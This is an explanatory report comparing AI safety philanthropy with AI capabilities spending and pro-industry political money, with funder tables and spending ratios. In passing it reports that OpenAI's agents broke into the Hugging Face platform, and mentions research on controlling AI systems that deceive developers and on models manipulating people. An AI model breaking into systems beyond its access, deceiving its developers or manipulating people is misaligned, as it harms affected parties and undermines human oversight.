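# AI safety philanthropy compared with spending on AI capabilities and on pro-industry politics

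## What is being compared, and why does the comparison matter?

AI safety philanthropy is donated money meant to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, including human extinction. It funds research, policy work, training and advocacy, and much of it comes from a few people who made fortunes in technology. Companies spend heavily on building more capable AI, and since 2025 some of their executives and investors have also funded election campaigns against strict regulation. People who disagree about AI risk now also disagree about these sums, because each side suspects that the other's support was bought.

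Ten years ago, AI safety had little support. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, recalled that people used to find the interest in AI safety "really weird" (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, reports that by September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, and Elon Musk, had all endorsed finding ways to "pace" the most advanced AI development, and many US lawmakers were calling for regulation. People dispute how much of this change in opinion was due to money.

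*You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that in November 2025 David Sacks, President Donald Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed American distrust of AI mostly on money from a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy donors. He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium. Weiss-Blatt traced much of their funding to a small circle in effective altruism, a movement that urges donors to use evidence to do the most good. She estimated that the circle had spent more than $1 billion on AI risk and called the resulting ecosystem "top down". Critics with no stake in the industry also examine the funding. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) cites grants from OpenAI and from Coefficient Giving, which it calls by its earlier name, as signs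 of how many resources the topic of superintelligence has attracted.

Defenders of the safety groups reply that their donors spend little compared with the industry. EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale*, a wiki page that is only a rough guide, puts capabilities investment at 100 to 150 times safety spending, and notes that the ratio depends heavily on what counts as safety. Johnston adds that the charge of paid influence also applies to the accusers. He collected more than 10,000 posts on X and found that accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups did much to spread the attack on safety advocates. His method can identify who spread the message but cannot show that anyone paid for a given post, and he also found busy accounts with no known industry ties. He grants that many safety groups are well funded and deserve scepticism.

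### The two arguments

Written out as premises, the donor argument runs:

1. A small circle of donors paid for most of the groups that warn of severe risk from AI.
2. Their money was large compared with whatever else was shaping opinion on the subject.
3. Money on that scale can make researchers, officials or the public accept a claim that the evidence alone would not have led them to accept.
4. So the growing acceptance of AI risk owes more to the donors than to the evidence.

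The outspending argument runs:

1. AI companies and their investors spend a hundred times as much as the safety donors, or more.
2. They gain when people believe that AI is safe to build fast and regulate lightly.
3. If the donors' money could buy belief, the companies' money would have bought far more of it.
4. Concern about AI risk has grown all the same.
5. So money does not explain the concern, and if money has bent the debate, it has bent it in the industry's favour.

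Both arguments make one claim about the amount of money and another about what that amount can do, but people who quote the sums usually leave the second claim unstated. Even if Weiss-Blatt's figure of a billion is right, the money could have built organisations without changing anyone's mind. Berger told Smith that Redwood Research, a safety group that OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, belongs to an infrastructure that "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". This is a large concession to the donor argument's claim that donors paid for the groups, but it does not show whether Redwood's researchers reach their conclusions because of their funder.

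As evidence of an effect, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweigh its harms, against 39% of Americans. This evidence is weak because China and the United States differ in many ways besides the activities of American donors, and the poll asked about benefits and harms, not catastrophe. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job loss, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about. If he is right, the public's distrust and the experts' concern may have different causes, and we can learn little from a poll of the public about why researchers worry.

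The amount AI companies spend does not show how much they influence opinion about AI safety. Most of their money goes on chips, data centres and engineers, and building a data centre does not directly persuade anyone that AI is safe. It may do so indirectly, by giving more people a livelihood that depends on AI, but that would need to be shown. The premise about the companies' interests is also only partly true. At the end of 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely reviewed technology executives' public statements for The Obsolete Newsletter and found that Musk was the only serving head of a Big Tech firm to say outright that AI threatens human existence. The heads of Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia played the danger down, but executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said that AI could lead to extinction. Because executives disagree publicly about the danger, the industry's total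 spending cannot be counted as support for one side of the debate.

Some critics instead argue that AI companies pay to promote the warnings as advertising, as a distraction from present harms, or as a bid for regulatory capture through rules that would shut out smaller rivals. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers that experts without ties to the big companies are just as worried, and that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is a reasonably good reply to the argument about companies, but it doesn't address the argument about donors, since a researcher with no company ties may still live on a safety donor's grant.

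The comparison matters because few people can judge the technical case. Legislators and voters mostly rely on what researchers think, and agreement among researchers is a good guide only to the extent that it follows the evidence. A manufactured consensus is agreement among experts that exists because of who was paid, not because of the evidence. Proving that concern about AI risk was a manufactured consensus would remove one reason to believe in the risk, but it would not show that the risk is unreal. Adelstein is therefore right that the support of some wealthy people "isn't an argument against it". The donor argument is about how far to trust the experts, and it would need to show that funding changed what they concluded or who became an expert.

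### Three kinds of spending

Safety philanthropy, as defined above, covers only donated money. It excludes the salaries companies pay their own safety researchers, even if that research reduces the same risks. A ratio based on all safety spending, like the wiki's, therefore doesn't measure philanthropy alone.

Capabilities spending pays for making AI systems more capable or building the computing infrastructure they run on, regardless of the spender's views on risk. Accelerationist spending pays for efforts to persuade voters, officials or the public that AI should be developed fast and regulated lightly. Paid social-media posts are one example. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (2026) identifies more than 80 influencers who were probably paid to share largely pro-industry articles, some of which attacked "AI doomers".

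Spending on AI capabilities should be counted separately from accelerationist spending, as Anthropic's case shows. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in September 2026 and has also asked the US government to regulate the industry. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, is suspicious of these warnings because he saw no substantive sign that the company was reining in its own models. Whatever Amodei's motives, Anthropic gave $20 million early in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that advocates AI safety, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Counting Anthropic's computing bill as "money against regulation" would therefore assign it to the political side that the company funds a group to oppose.

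The opposite mistake is to treat all company money in politics as one bloc. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) adds the political gifts of OpenAI, Anthropic and several executives and investors into a single total for "Big AI". That total suits the Center's concern, which is that corporations drown out voters. But it doesn't show which side of the AI risk debate has more money, because some of these donors are paying to defeat each other's candidates.

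Anthropic's gift is hard to classify. It fits the definition of safety philanthropy because it is money donated for safety advocacy, but it comes from a company that the rules would bind and that Sacks has accused of regulatory capture. The comparison should list such gifts separately from those of foundations and individuals, so that readers can decide whether to include them.

### The main spenders

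- Coefficient Giving, which went by the name Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mainly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and it funds global health and farm animal welfare as well as AI safety.
- Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, is another large safety donor and, like Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes.
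- The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and makes grants of its own, some of them for online videos and other media.
- The OpenAI Foundation, a new and very large charity, lists "AI resilience" among its main areas.
- The frontier labs, meaning the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do much of the capabilities spending.
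- Leading the Future is a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates; the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped to launch it in 2025 to discourage AI regulation.
- Build American AI, its sister group, pays for pro-industry advertising and is an undisclosed-donor nonprofit, an advocacy group that need not publish who funds it.
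- Public First Action, the group that took Anthropic's $20 million, is also an undisclosed-donor nonprofit, and has ties to three super PACs.

### What a sum of money counts

Even after the spenders are sorted, the same money can appear as very different figures. If a donor promises a grant of $68 million over three years, a table of commitments shows all $68 million in the year of the promise. A table of payments shows about $23 million in each of the three years, if the donor pays in equal parts. Both tables are correct, but the grant looks three times as large in the table of commitments when its first-year figure is compared with one year of a company's spending.

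Real announcements follow the same pattern. In November 2026 Coefficient Giving promised a further $3.5 billion to programmes recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Of this, $1.5 billion is for 2027 and $2 billion is for 2027 and 2028 together (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). The whole sum is a 2026 commitment, but none of it is planned spending for that year. The money goes to global health rather than AI, so treating Coefficient Giving's total as a measure of safety philanthropy would be badly misleading.

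Wealth is even harder to compare with annual spending, because it is a total held at one time rather than an amount spent each year. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that share listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Berger told Smith that if the donors spent a tenth of their assets each year, this would mean something like $40 billion a year for all causes. The technology site TNW stresses that this is a modelled projection that depends on both listings, not a commitment. Anthropic has since gone public, and KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares and its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity. Those pledges are also holdings whose value moves with the share price, and they become comparable with a research budget only as someone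 turns them into grants.

Comparisons of political spending can mislead because the sums groups announce can differ from those they report to the regulator. Leading the Future launched in 2025 with more than $100 million, according to its backers. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported in October 2026 that, according to the latest filings, the group and its affiliated committees had spent $28.4 million and held a little over $20 million in cash, together about half the launch sum. Some of the difference is explained by Brockman's withdrawal of a $25 million donation after protests from OpenAI's staff.

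A spending total is also hard to interpret without knowing the size of its arena, meaning the field of activity in which the money can buy influence, such as technical research, elections or lobbying. The $68 million grant would be a tiny share of a frontier lab's computing budget, but in a research specialty with few other funders it might be the largest grant ever made, and it could determine who gets hired there for years.

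*The $43 Billion Machine*, which the conservative advocacy group Bull Moose Project wrote before the 2026 midterm elections, gets most of these points wrong. Its headline figure adds $5.9 billion that the donors have already "deployed" to $37.8 billion that they have only pledged. Its summary gives $3.9 billion as Coefficient Giving's grants, without separating grants for AI from those for malaria or farm animals. It puts the donors' political giving at more than $611 million, about a tenth of the money deployed. Yet Buzzetti, in *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence*, says that $6 billion has gone to "Democrats and left-wing causes". The summary also gives 99.8% as the share of the $611 million that went to Democrats, while Buzzetti gives the same percentage as the Democratic share of donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees, a much smaller group.

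Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the *New York Post*'s account of these figures deceptive, and points out that the Bull Moose Project is itself financially connected to a conservative institute that Trump has funded. The $43 billion is flawed because it includes pledges, party donations and grants for other causes, a problem separate from those connections, though they are worth knowing about. An estimate of safety philanthropy would leave those items out, and the summary does not contain one.

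## How much do philanthropists spend on AI safety?

Donors committed roughly $0.5 billion to AI safety in 2025, and their total for 2026 will probably fall between $1.3 billion and $1.8 billion. Both figures are sums of individual funders' commitments, not payments. The range for 2026 is wide because the amounts for two large funders are partly guesswork.

### The largest funder

Most of the money passes through Coefficient Giving. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding" in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Fieldbuilding means training people and helping new organisations to start. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, and by September it was on track to commit over $1 billion that year.

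Coefficient Giving had not been sure of such growth. In March 2026, Berger warned in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because some teams would spend their time starting new organisations that could absorb more money later. Even a funder's own forecast can therefore be badly wrong, and much of the 2026 total rests on forecasts.

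The letter also gives figures for technical AI safety alone, of $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. The 2025 figure covers more than 200 grants. If the $351 million includes all of that $157 million, as its label suggests, then more than half of the 2025 money went to security and fieldbuilding. Quoting the $351 million as research spending would overstate that spending by a factor of two.

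It is unclear whether the $351 million includes grants for AI governance and policy. Policy isn't among the three kinds of work in the label, and Coefficient Giving mentions its AI policy work in Washington separately. But in his letter, Berger uses "AI safety and security" as a name for the whole field, including governance. The grants Coefficient Giving has published for 2025, in its AI fund and a broader fund for global catastrophic risks, total about $400 million, and it does not publish every grant. The extra $49 million might be policy grants, or it might be grants from the broader fund that have little to do with AI. The safest figure to use is $351 million, though the true figure may be $50 million higher, or more.

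### The other funders

Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors on where to give, directed more than $60 million to reducing AI risk in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away Jaan Tallinn's money, recommended 89 grants totalling about $35 million. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit concerned with AI misuse and cooperation between AI systems, gave about $30 million. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, put $10 million into an academic research programme on AI safety. Four smaller funds make grants to individuals and new projects.

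| Funder | 2025, $ million | 2026 low, $ million | 2026 high, $ million | Where the 2026 figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 351 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Its own forecast of "over $1 billion" |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 177 | 350 | Growth in its published total from January to June; the high figure doubles this |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0 | 250 | A guess at its whole AI resilience programme |
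| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 | 100 | Its own plan |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | 30 | Midpoint of its planned $20–40 million |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 | 20 | Expected size of its first round |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | 20 | An estimate |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 10 | 10 | 10 | $30 million raised over three years |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 | 6 | Double its first half-year |
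| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 | 4 | Its own plan |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 3 | 3 | 3 | An estimate; the fund has published no recent accounts |
| **Total** | **505** | **1,370** | **1,793** | |

With the $400 million of published grants in place of Coefficient Giving's own $351 million, the 2025 total would be $554 million.

The high figure for Longview is doubtful. Its published running total, which starts in 2018, rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. Doubling that increase gives about $350 million for 2026, but one or two very large gifts in the spring could make that estimate wrong. The $89 million figure is also odd. If Longview directed over $60 million in 2025 alone, that leaves less than $29 million for the previous seven years. Longview may have been slow to update its website, in which case some of the 2026 increase belongs to 2025.

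The OpenAI Foundation is even harder to classify. Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs its AI resilience team, announced that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants (Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*). The programme covers engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people, but Zaremba did not say how the money divides among them. An even split would put about $33 million into model safety, though nothing suggests that the split is even. The low column leaves the foundation out, which surely undercounts its safety spending, because there is no basis for a specific figure.

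Later news about the foundation does little to settle this. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a Chinese news brief on the foundation's tax filing, reports that by December 2026 the foundation had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. The $1 billion covers all its causes, including medical research and jobs. The zero for 2025 is better supported. The foundation gave about $41 million that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), and nearly all of it can be traced to the $40.5 million for 208 community organisations described in the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026).

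Some dollars appear in the table twice. Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making its own grants in 2026. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund, an online platform for funding projects. Tallinn, Moskovitz, the Long-Term Future Fund and others provided the first money for Lightcone Commons. When two donors on Lightcone Commons want to support the same project, they split its cost in proportion to what each is giving that round. The platform's own total therefore counts each dollar once, but a table that lists both the platform and its donors can count the same dollar twice.

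Dropping Lightcone Commons, Manifund and BlueDot would remove all of this overlap and take only $30 million off the 2026 totals. A much larger amount, $423 million, is in doubt for Longview and the OpenAI Foundation. Longview and Coefficient Giving may also overlap, since both direct other people's money and could count the same gift.

The table also misses some donors. Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give, made five grants worth a little over $1 million in the first half of 2026 (*Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026*, 2026). The largest was $500,000 to the research group FAR.AI for tests of whether AI models will manipulate people. Astralis Foundation, a less prominent funder, is offering around $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer (*Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, 2026). Macroscopic is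 a partner, so part of the $10 million may already be counted in Macroscopic's row.

A bigger gap is the Future of Life Institute, which the table omits because this report has no comparable annual figure for it. The table also leaves out gifts that individuals make directly to safety groups. It excludes Anthropic's gift to Public First Action because the money came from a company, and the pledges of shares that KQED reported because they are still unspent.

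### Grants at the boundary

Humanity AI is the largest funder whose inclusion depends on how AI safety philanthropy is defined. Ten philanthropies lead this coalition, which plans to spend $500 million over five years. Spread evenly, that would be $100 million a year, enough to have made it the second-largest funder in the 2025 column and raised the total by a fifth. But the money has other purposes. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) offers $10 million for projects in education, labour and the economy, and the humanities and arts, which the coalition calls central to its work. A grant to help teachers decide how schools use AI is not meant to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, so it is not safety philanthropy.

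It would be a mistake to add Humanity AI's $10 million to a total attributed to "doomers". The coalition does belong in a count of who funds distrust of AI in general, because Humanity AI (2026) intends part of the money for efforts to "challenge AI that doesn't serve communities", and such efforts could well make Americans more wary of the technology. But a total that includes the coalition no longer comes only from a small circle worried about extinction, so the donor argument loses much of its point.

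Biosecurity is harder to classify. Coefficient Giving committed $30 million to it in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in the first part of 2026, all in addition to the AI figures. Advanced AI is one reason concern has grown, since a capable model could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. Zaremba makes that argument for the OpenAI Foundation's biosecurity grants. But better masks, cleaner indoor air and early detection would also help against a natural pandemic, so people would have reasons to fund them even if AI did not exist.

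Biosecurity grants should be counted the same way for every funder, but the high column includes the OpenAI Foundation's and leaves out Coefficient Giving's. A consistent broad count would raise the high total for 2026 by at least $150 million, to more than $1.9 billion. If the count were consistently narrow, it would exclude the foundation's pandemic, cybersecurity and youth grants and be much closer to the low total.

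The table should include only Schmidt Sciences' safety programme, because its wider AI portfolio includes work to make AI more capable. Counting the whole portfolio as safety spending because some of it is would repeat the mistake the Bull Moose Project made with Coefficient Giving.

### How the money grew

Spending on AI safety was small in the late 2010s. Rough estimates put it at about $9 million in 2017, and put giving from effective altruist sources at about $40 million in 2019. The 2019 figure covers only one group of donors, so the two can't be compared to measure growth.

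Coefficient Giving began funding AI safety in 2015, when by Berger's account very few philanthropists were thinking seriously about the risks. It mostly paid for training and for young research centres. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student project that became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which prepares people for careers in the field. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, and by its own count over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Some of them would have entered the field anyway, since applicants are already interested in it. Still, the grant is a reason not to judge influence by size, since it was less than a thousandth of what Coefficient Giving committed in August 2026.

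Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants since 2014 at about $336 million, including about $46 million in 2023. Coefficient Giving reports the same number for technical safety alone in 2024, which may be a coincidence or a mix-up. If the 2023 figure is right and covers the same kinds of work as the later totals, the funder's AI safety giving nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2024.

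Weiss-Blatt's estimate that the effective altruist circle had spent more than $1 billion on AI risk by late 2025 is about right, though the total may have passed $1 billion a little later. If the wiki's $336 million runs to the end of 2023, adding $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025 brings Coefficient Giving's total to $855 million. If the wiki's figure already includes 2024, the total is $687 million. Adding Longview's $89 million and the more than $100 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a sister programme have distributed, most of it for AI, gives a range of about $0.9–1.0 billion.

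The timing of the donations matters more than whether they totaled $0.9 billion or $1.1 billion by the end of 2025. If donors had committed around $1 billion by then and commit at least $1.3 billion in 2026, more than half of all AI safety philanthropy to date will come from 2026. Those 2026 grants cannot have caused the distrust of AI that Sacks was already complaining about in November 2025. Anyone who thinks donors created that distrust has to show that they did it with the earlier, much smaller sums.

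### A few donors and a few very large grants

Coefficient Giving accounted for 70% of the 2025 total. Together with Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, it accounted for 88%. Coefficient Giving's share in 2026 will be between 56% and 73%, depending mostly on how much the OpenAI Foundation and Longview give. The donor argument's premise that a small group of funders provides most of the field's philanthropy is correct.

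Some of the money Coefficient Giving directs comes from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna, whose foundation is called Good Ventures. In 2025, Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all causes, including more than $200 million from these other donors. It does not say how much of this outside money went to AI. If other donors supplied the same share of its AI funding as of its funding overall, about a fifth, then the couple supplied roughly 55% of the 2025 total for AI safety.

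Decisions are concentrated as well. About 30 of Coefficient Giving's staff appear to work on AI safety grants. To move faster, it has reduced the number of people who must actively approve a typical grant to one, besides the staff member who investigated it. A few dozen people choose where most of the world's AI safety donations go, and if they shared a mistaken view about which research is promising, few other funders would be large enough to correct it. In the letter, Berger warns against the trap of thinking that a funder has all the answers and treating grantees "almost like subcontractors". To know how well Coefficient Giving follows this advice, one would have to look at which applicants it turned down.

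The grants themselves have grown quickly. Coefficient Giving made most of its grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks, a category that includes AI and pandemics, in 2026. Three of the largest for AI are:

- $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving that will do alignment research, meaning work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. It is the largest AI safety grant that Coefficient Giving has ever made.
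- More than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they are trying to deceive their developers. Coefficient Giving's staff have recommended this sum.
- $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on how fast AI is advancing. This is more than double what Epoch received from the same funder in the previous four years.

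*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Redwood was running on a $36 million grant. This could be one year's share of a two-year grant of $72 million, or it could be a separate, earlier award. Adding the $36 million to the $72 million could therefore count the same money twice.

The three grants come to about $300 million, close to a third of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026 and nearly twice its AI total for 2024. Redwood and Epoch will together receive about $138 million, but only $58 million of it in the first year if the money arrives in equal yearly installments. If all of Coefficient Giving's 2026 grants ran for two years, its $1 billion would pay for about $500 million of work a year, which is the figure to compare with a company's annual budget.

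Money may no longer be the main limit on how fast the field can grow. Coefficient Giving says that it is held back mainly by its own staff time, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. It is encouraging groups to ask for more, including for computing power and for salaries that can compete with those at AI companies. Twelve days after its first conversation with Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, it approved $10 million for him to set up an institute that would draw top mathematicians into AI safety. The speed and size of the grants are consistent with a donor trying to buy researchers' opinions, but also with one who thinks that the danger is close and that too few people are working on it.

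This concentration also exposes the field to a fall in the value of AI companies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Manifund founder Austin Chen suspects that both Tallinn and Moskovitz have much of their wealth tied to AI. The OpenAI Foundation's assets are almost entirely a stake in OpenAI. If Chen is right, a crash could shrink the assets of several of the largest funders at once, and organisations that had tripled in size on a three-year grant would have few other funders to turn to when it ran out.

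## How much is spent on making AI more capable?

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to invest $720–740 billion in 2026, about 400 times the highest estimate of that year's safety philanthropy. Anthropic's research budget is about 11 times that estimate. These ratios are based on different kinds of spending. The narrowest measure of capabilities spending is research and development at the frontier labs. A wider one is the total cost of running those labs, and the widest is capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips.

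### Research and development

The best figures come from Anthropic, which had to disclose its finances before it could sell shares to the public. It filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26 and amended it in November. OpenAI is still privately held and has published nothing comparable.

Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026. R&D World, a trade magazine, found that this exceeded the research budgets of the drug companies Merck, Eli Lilly and Pfizer. The figure is almost certainly Anthropic's full research budget, including salaries. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, describes it as computing and infrastructure costs for research, but that can't be right, because Anthropic's total computing and infrastructure costs for those six months, including the costs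 of serving customers, were $8.945 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026).

Kahn also gives $2.4 billion as the cost of serving paying customers. If that was all spent on computing, research used at most $6.5 billion of computing, or two-thirds of the research budget. Much of the rest must be pay, since Anthropic's staff cost it more than $100,000 per person per month (Hale 2026, *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*).

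The budget has grown fast. Before the filing, Epoch AI, a Coefficient Giving grantee, estimated that Anthropic's costs for 2025 were $9.7 billion, made up of $4.1 billion for research computing, $2.7 billion for computing for customers and $2.9 billion for staff. By that estimate, Anthropic spent about as much on research in the first half of 2026 as it did on everything in 2025.

Doubling the half-year figure gives $19.5 billion for 2026. Donors will probably commit between $1.37 billion and $1.79 billion to AI safety that year, so one lab's research would cost 11 to 14 times as much as all safety philanthropy. The actual ratio is probably higher, because Anthropic's costs rose sharply after June.

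Research and development spending is the closest match to the definition of capabilities spending, but it includes some work that doesn't belong. The total presumably includes Anthropic's safety researchers, as well as product work that makes a model more convenient but not more capable. It also leaves out the other labs, some of which are much smaller. Epoch AI took figures for two Chinese developers from their share prospectuses. MiniMax's costs were $314 million in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai's were $312 million in the first half. Safety donors committed roughly $505 million in 2025, about what it costs to run a lab of that size for a year.

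### Total operating costs

Anthropic's operating costs rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.5 billion in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Much of the rise came from computing. Anthropic rented $5 billion of computing at short notice, which costs more than capacity contracted years ahead (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

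OpenAI's costs have to be worked out from its results. It had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. An operating loss is costs minus revenue, so its costs were about $20.9 billion. The adjusted loss leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Wall Street Journal. Adding that pay brings OpenAI's costs to about $23.5 billion.

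OpenAI spent about $227 million a day in the third quarter, excluding pay in shares. At that rate, $1.8 billion of philanthropy would cover about eight days of the company's spending. If the donors commit only $1.37 billion, it would cover about six.

Operating costs are a poor measure of capabilities spending because they include the cost of answering customers' requests. When an accountant asks Claude to check a spreadsheet, Anthropic pays for the computing, but this doesn't make the model more capable. Research made up 57% of Anthropic's operating costs in the first half of 2026, and serving customers made up about 14%. The rest went to other costs, such as sales and administration.

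Anthropic's third-quarter costs also include a $2.0 billion accounting charge for matching its employees' donations to charity. That is more than the highest estimate of safety philanthropy for the whole year, and some of the matched money may eventually reach safety groups. Comparing Anthropic's total operating costs with safety philanthropy therefore counts a large charitable charge as spending on capabilities.

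Anthropic's and OpenAI's totals are not quite comparable. Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales. Anthropic's costs presumably include the partners' cut, so they look larger next to OpenAI's than they would if both companies used the same rules.

OpenAI's research budget is unknown, but it can be roughly estimated from Anthropic's accounts. If research makes up 57% of costs at both companies, excluding the charitable charge, Anthropic spent about $8.9 billion on research in the third quarter and OpenAI about $13.5 billion. At that rate, the two companies together would spend roughly $90 billion a year, or 50 to 65 times safety philanthropy. This estimate could easily be off by a third, because OpenAI has little reason to count the cost of serving its many free users as research, and because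 both companies spent less in the first half of the year.

### Anthropic's cash and commitments

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, according to its filing, but $72.4 billion of that came from revaluing notes and similar instruments as the company became more valuable, rather than from spending on AI. The operating loss was $693 million.

Anthropic also has a great deal of unspent money. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully 2026) puts the company's cash and short-term investments at $122 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) gives $131 billion, out of $141 billion raised. Nolan's figure of $146.6 billion for the end of September includes a credit line. On any of these figures, most of the investors' money is unspent, and customers have paid for most of the research. Much of Anthropic's spending is therefore evidence of what businesses will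 pay for software, unlike a grant, which is evidence of what a donor wants.

The commitments are larger still, and the totals in the press differ because the writers counted different contracts on different dates:

- Tully added up seven contracts for computing services and equipment at $630 billion, of which Anthropic cannot cancel 70%.
- Kahn put the total at up to $750 billion, including deals to lease chips.
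- Rijo reported $895.4 billion from the amendment of November 2, which includes contracts signed after September.
- EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) took its figure from the amendment of November 10.

The $900.9 billion in payments is spread over almost two decades, and $70.7 billion of it falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. That is between 39 and 52 times a year of safety philanthropy. Dividing the full $900.9 billion by a year of safety philanthropy gives a ratio of at least 500 to 1, but this compares almost two decades of payments with one year of giving.

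Using Anthropic's own capital expenditure leads to the opposite error, an underestimate. It was $482 million in the first half of 2026, or just under $1 billion a year at that pace. Safety donors will commit more than that in 2026, so on this measure philanthropy outspends Anthropic. The figure is small because Anthropic has mostly rented its computers from other companies, and the spending on buildings and chips appears in those companies' accounts.

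### Capital expenditure

In late October 2026, Amazon expected to spend about $220 billion on capital projects that year, Google $195–205 billion, Meta $135–145 billion and Microsoft about $170 billion, for a total of $720–740 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects these figures and quotes matching statements to investors from Amazon and Google. *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same guidance for all four companies. The total is realistic. The companies had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September, including over $210 billion in the third quarter, so they need to spend at most about $225 billion in the fourth.

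This is the usual source of claims that industry outspends safety donors by hundreds to one. The arithmetic is simple:

- $720 billion ÷ $1.79 billion ≈ 400
- $740 billion ÷ $1.37 billion ≈ 540

The sum includes a lot of spending that has little to do with making AI more capable. Amazon's share covers warehouses and delivery as well as computing, and its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion it spent in the third quarter. Cloud divisions also rent computers to banks, shops and governments for ordinary work such as storing records. Amazon told investors that customers who buy AI services also buy more of these core services, so some of the new capacity is for ordinary work. Meta's servers also run its social networks. Google's spending is more concentrated on AI. It said the vast majority of its third-quarter spending went on technical infrastructure to support its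 AI investments, but that infrastructure is used to run AI products as well as to train new models. If only half of the four companies' spending were for AI of any kind, the ratio would fall to between 200 and 270 to 1.

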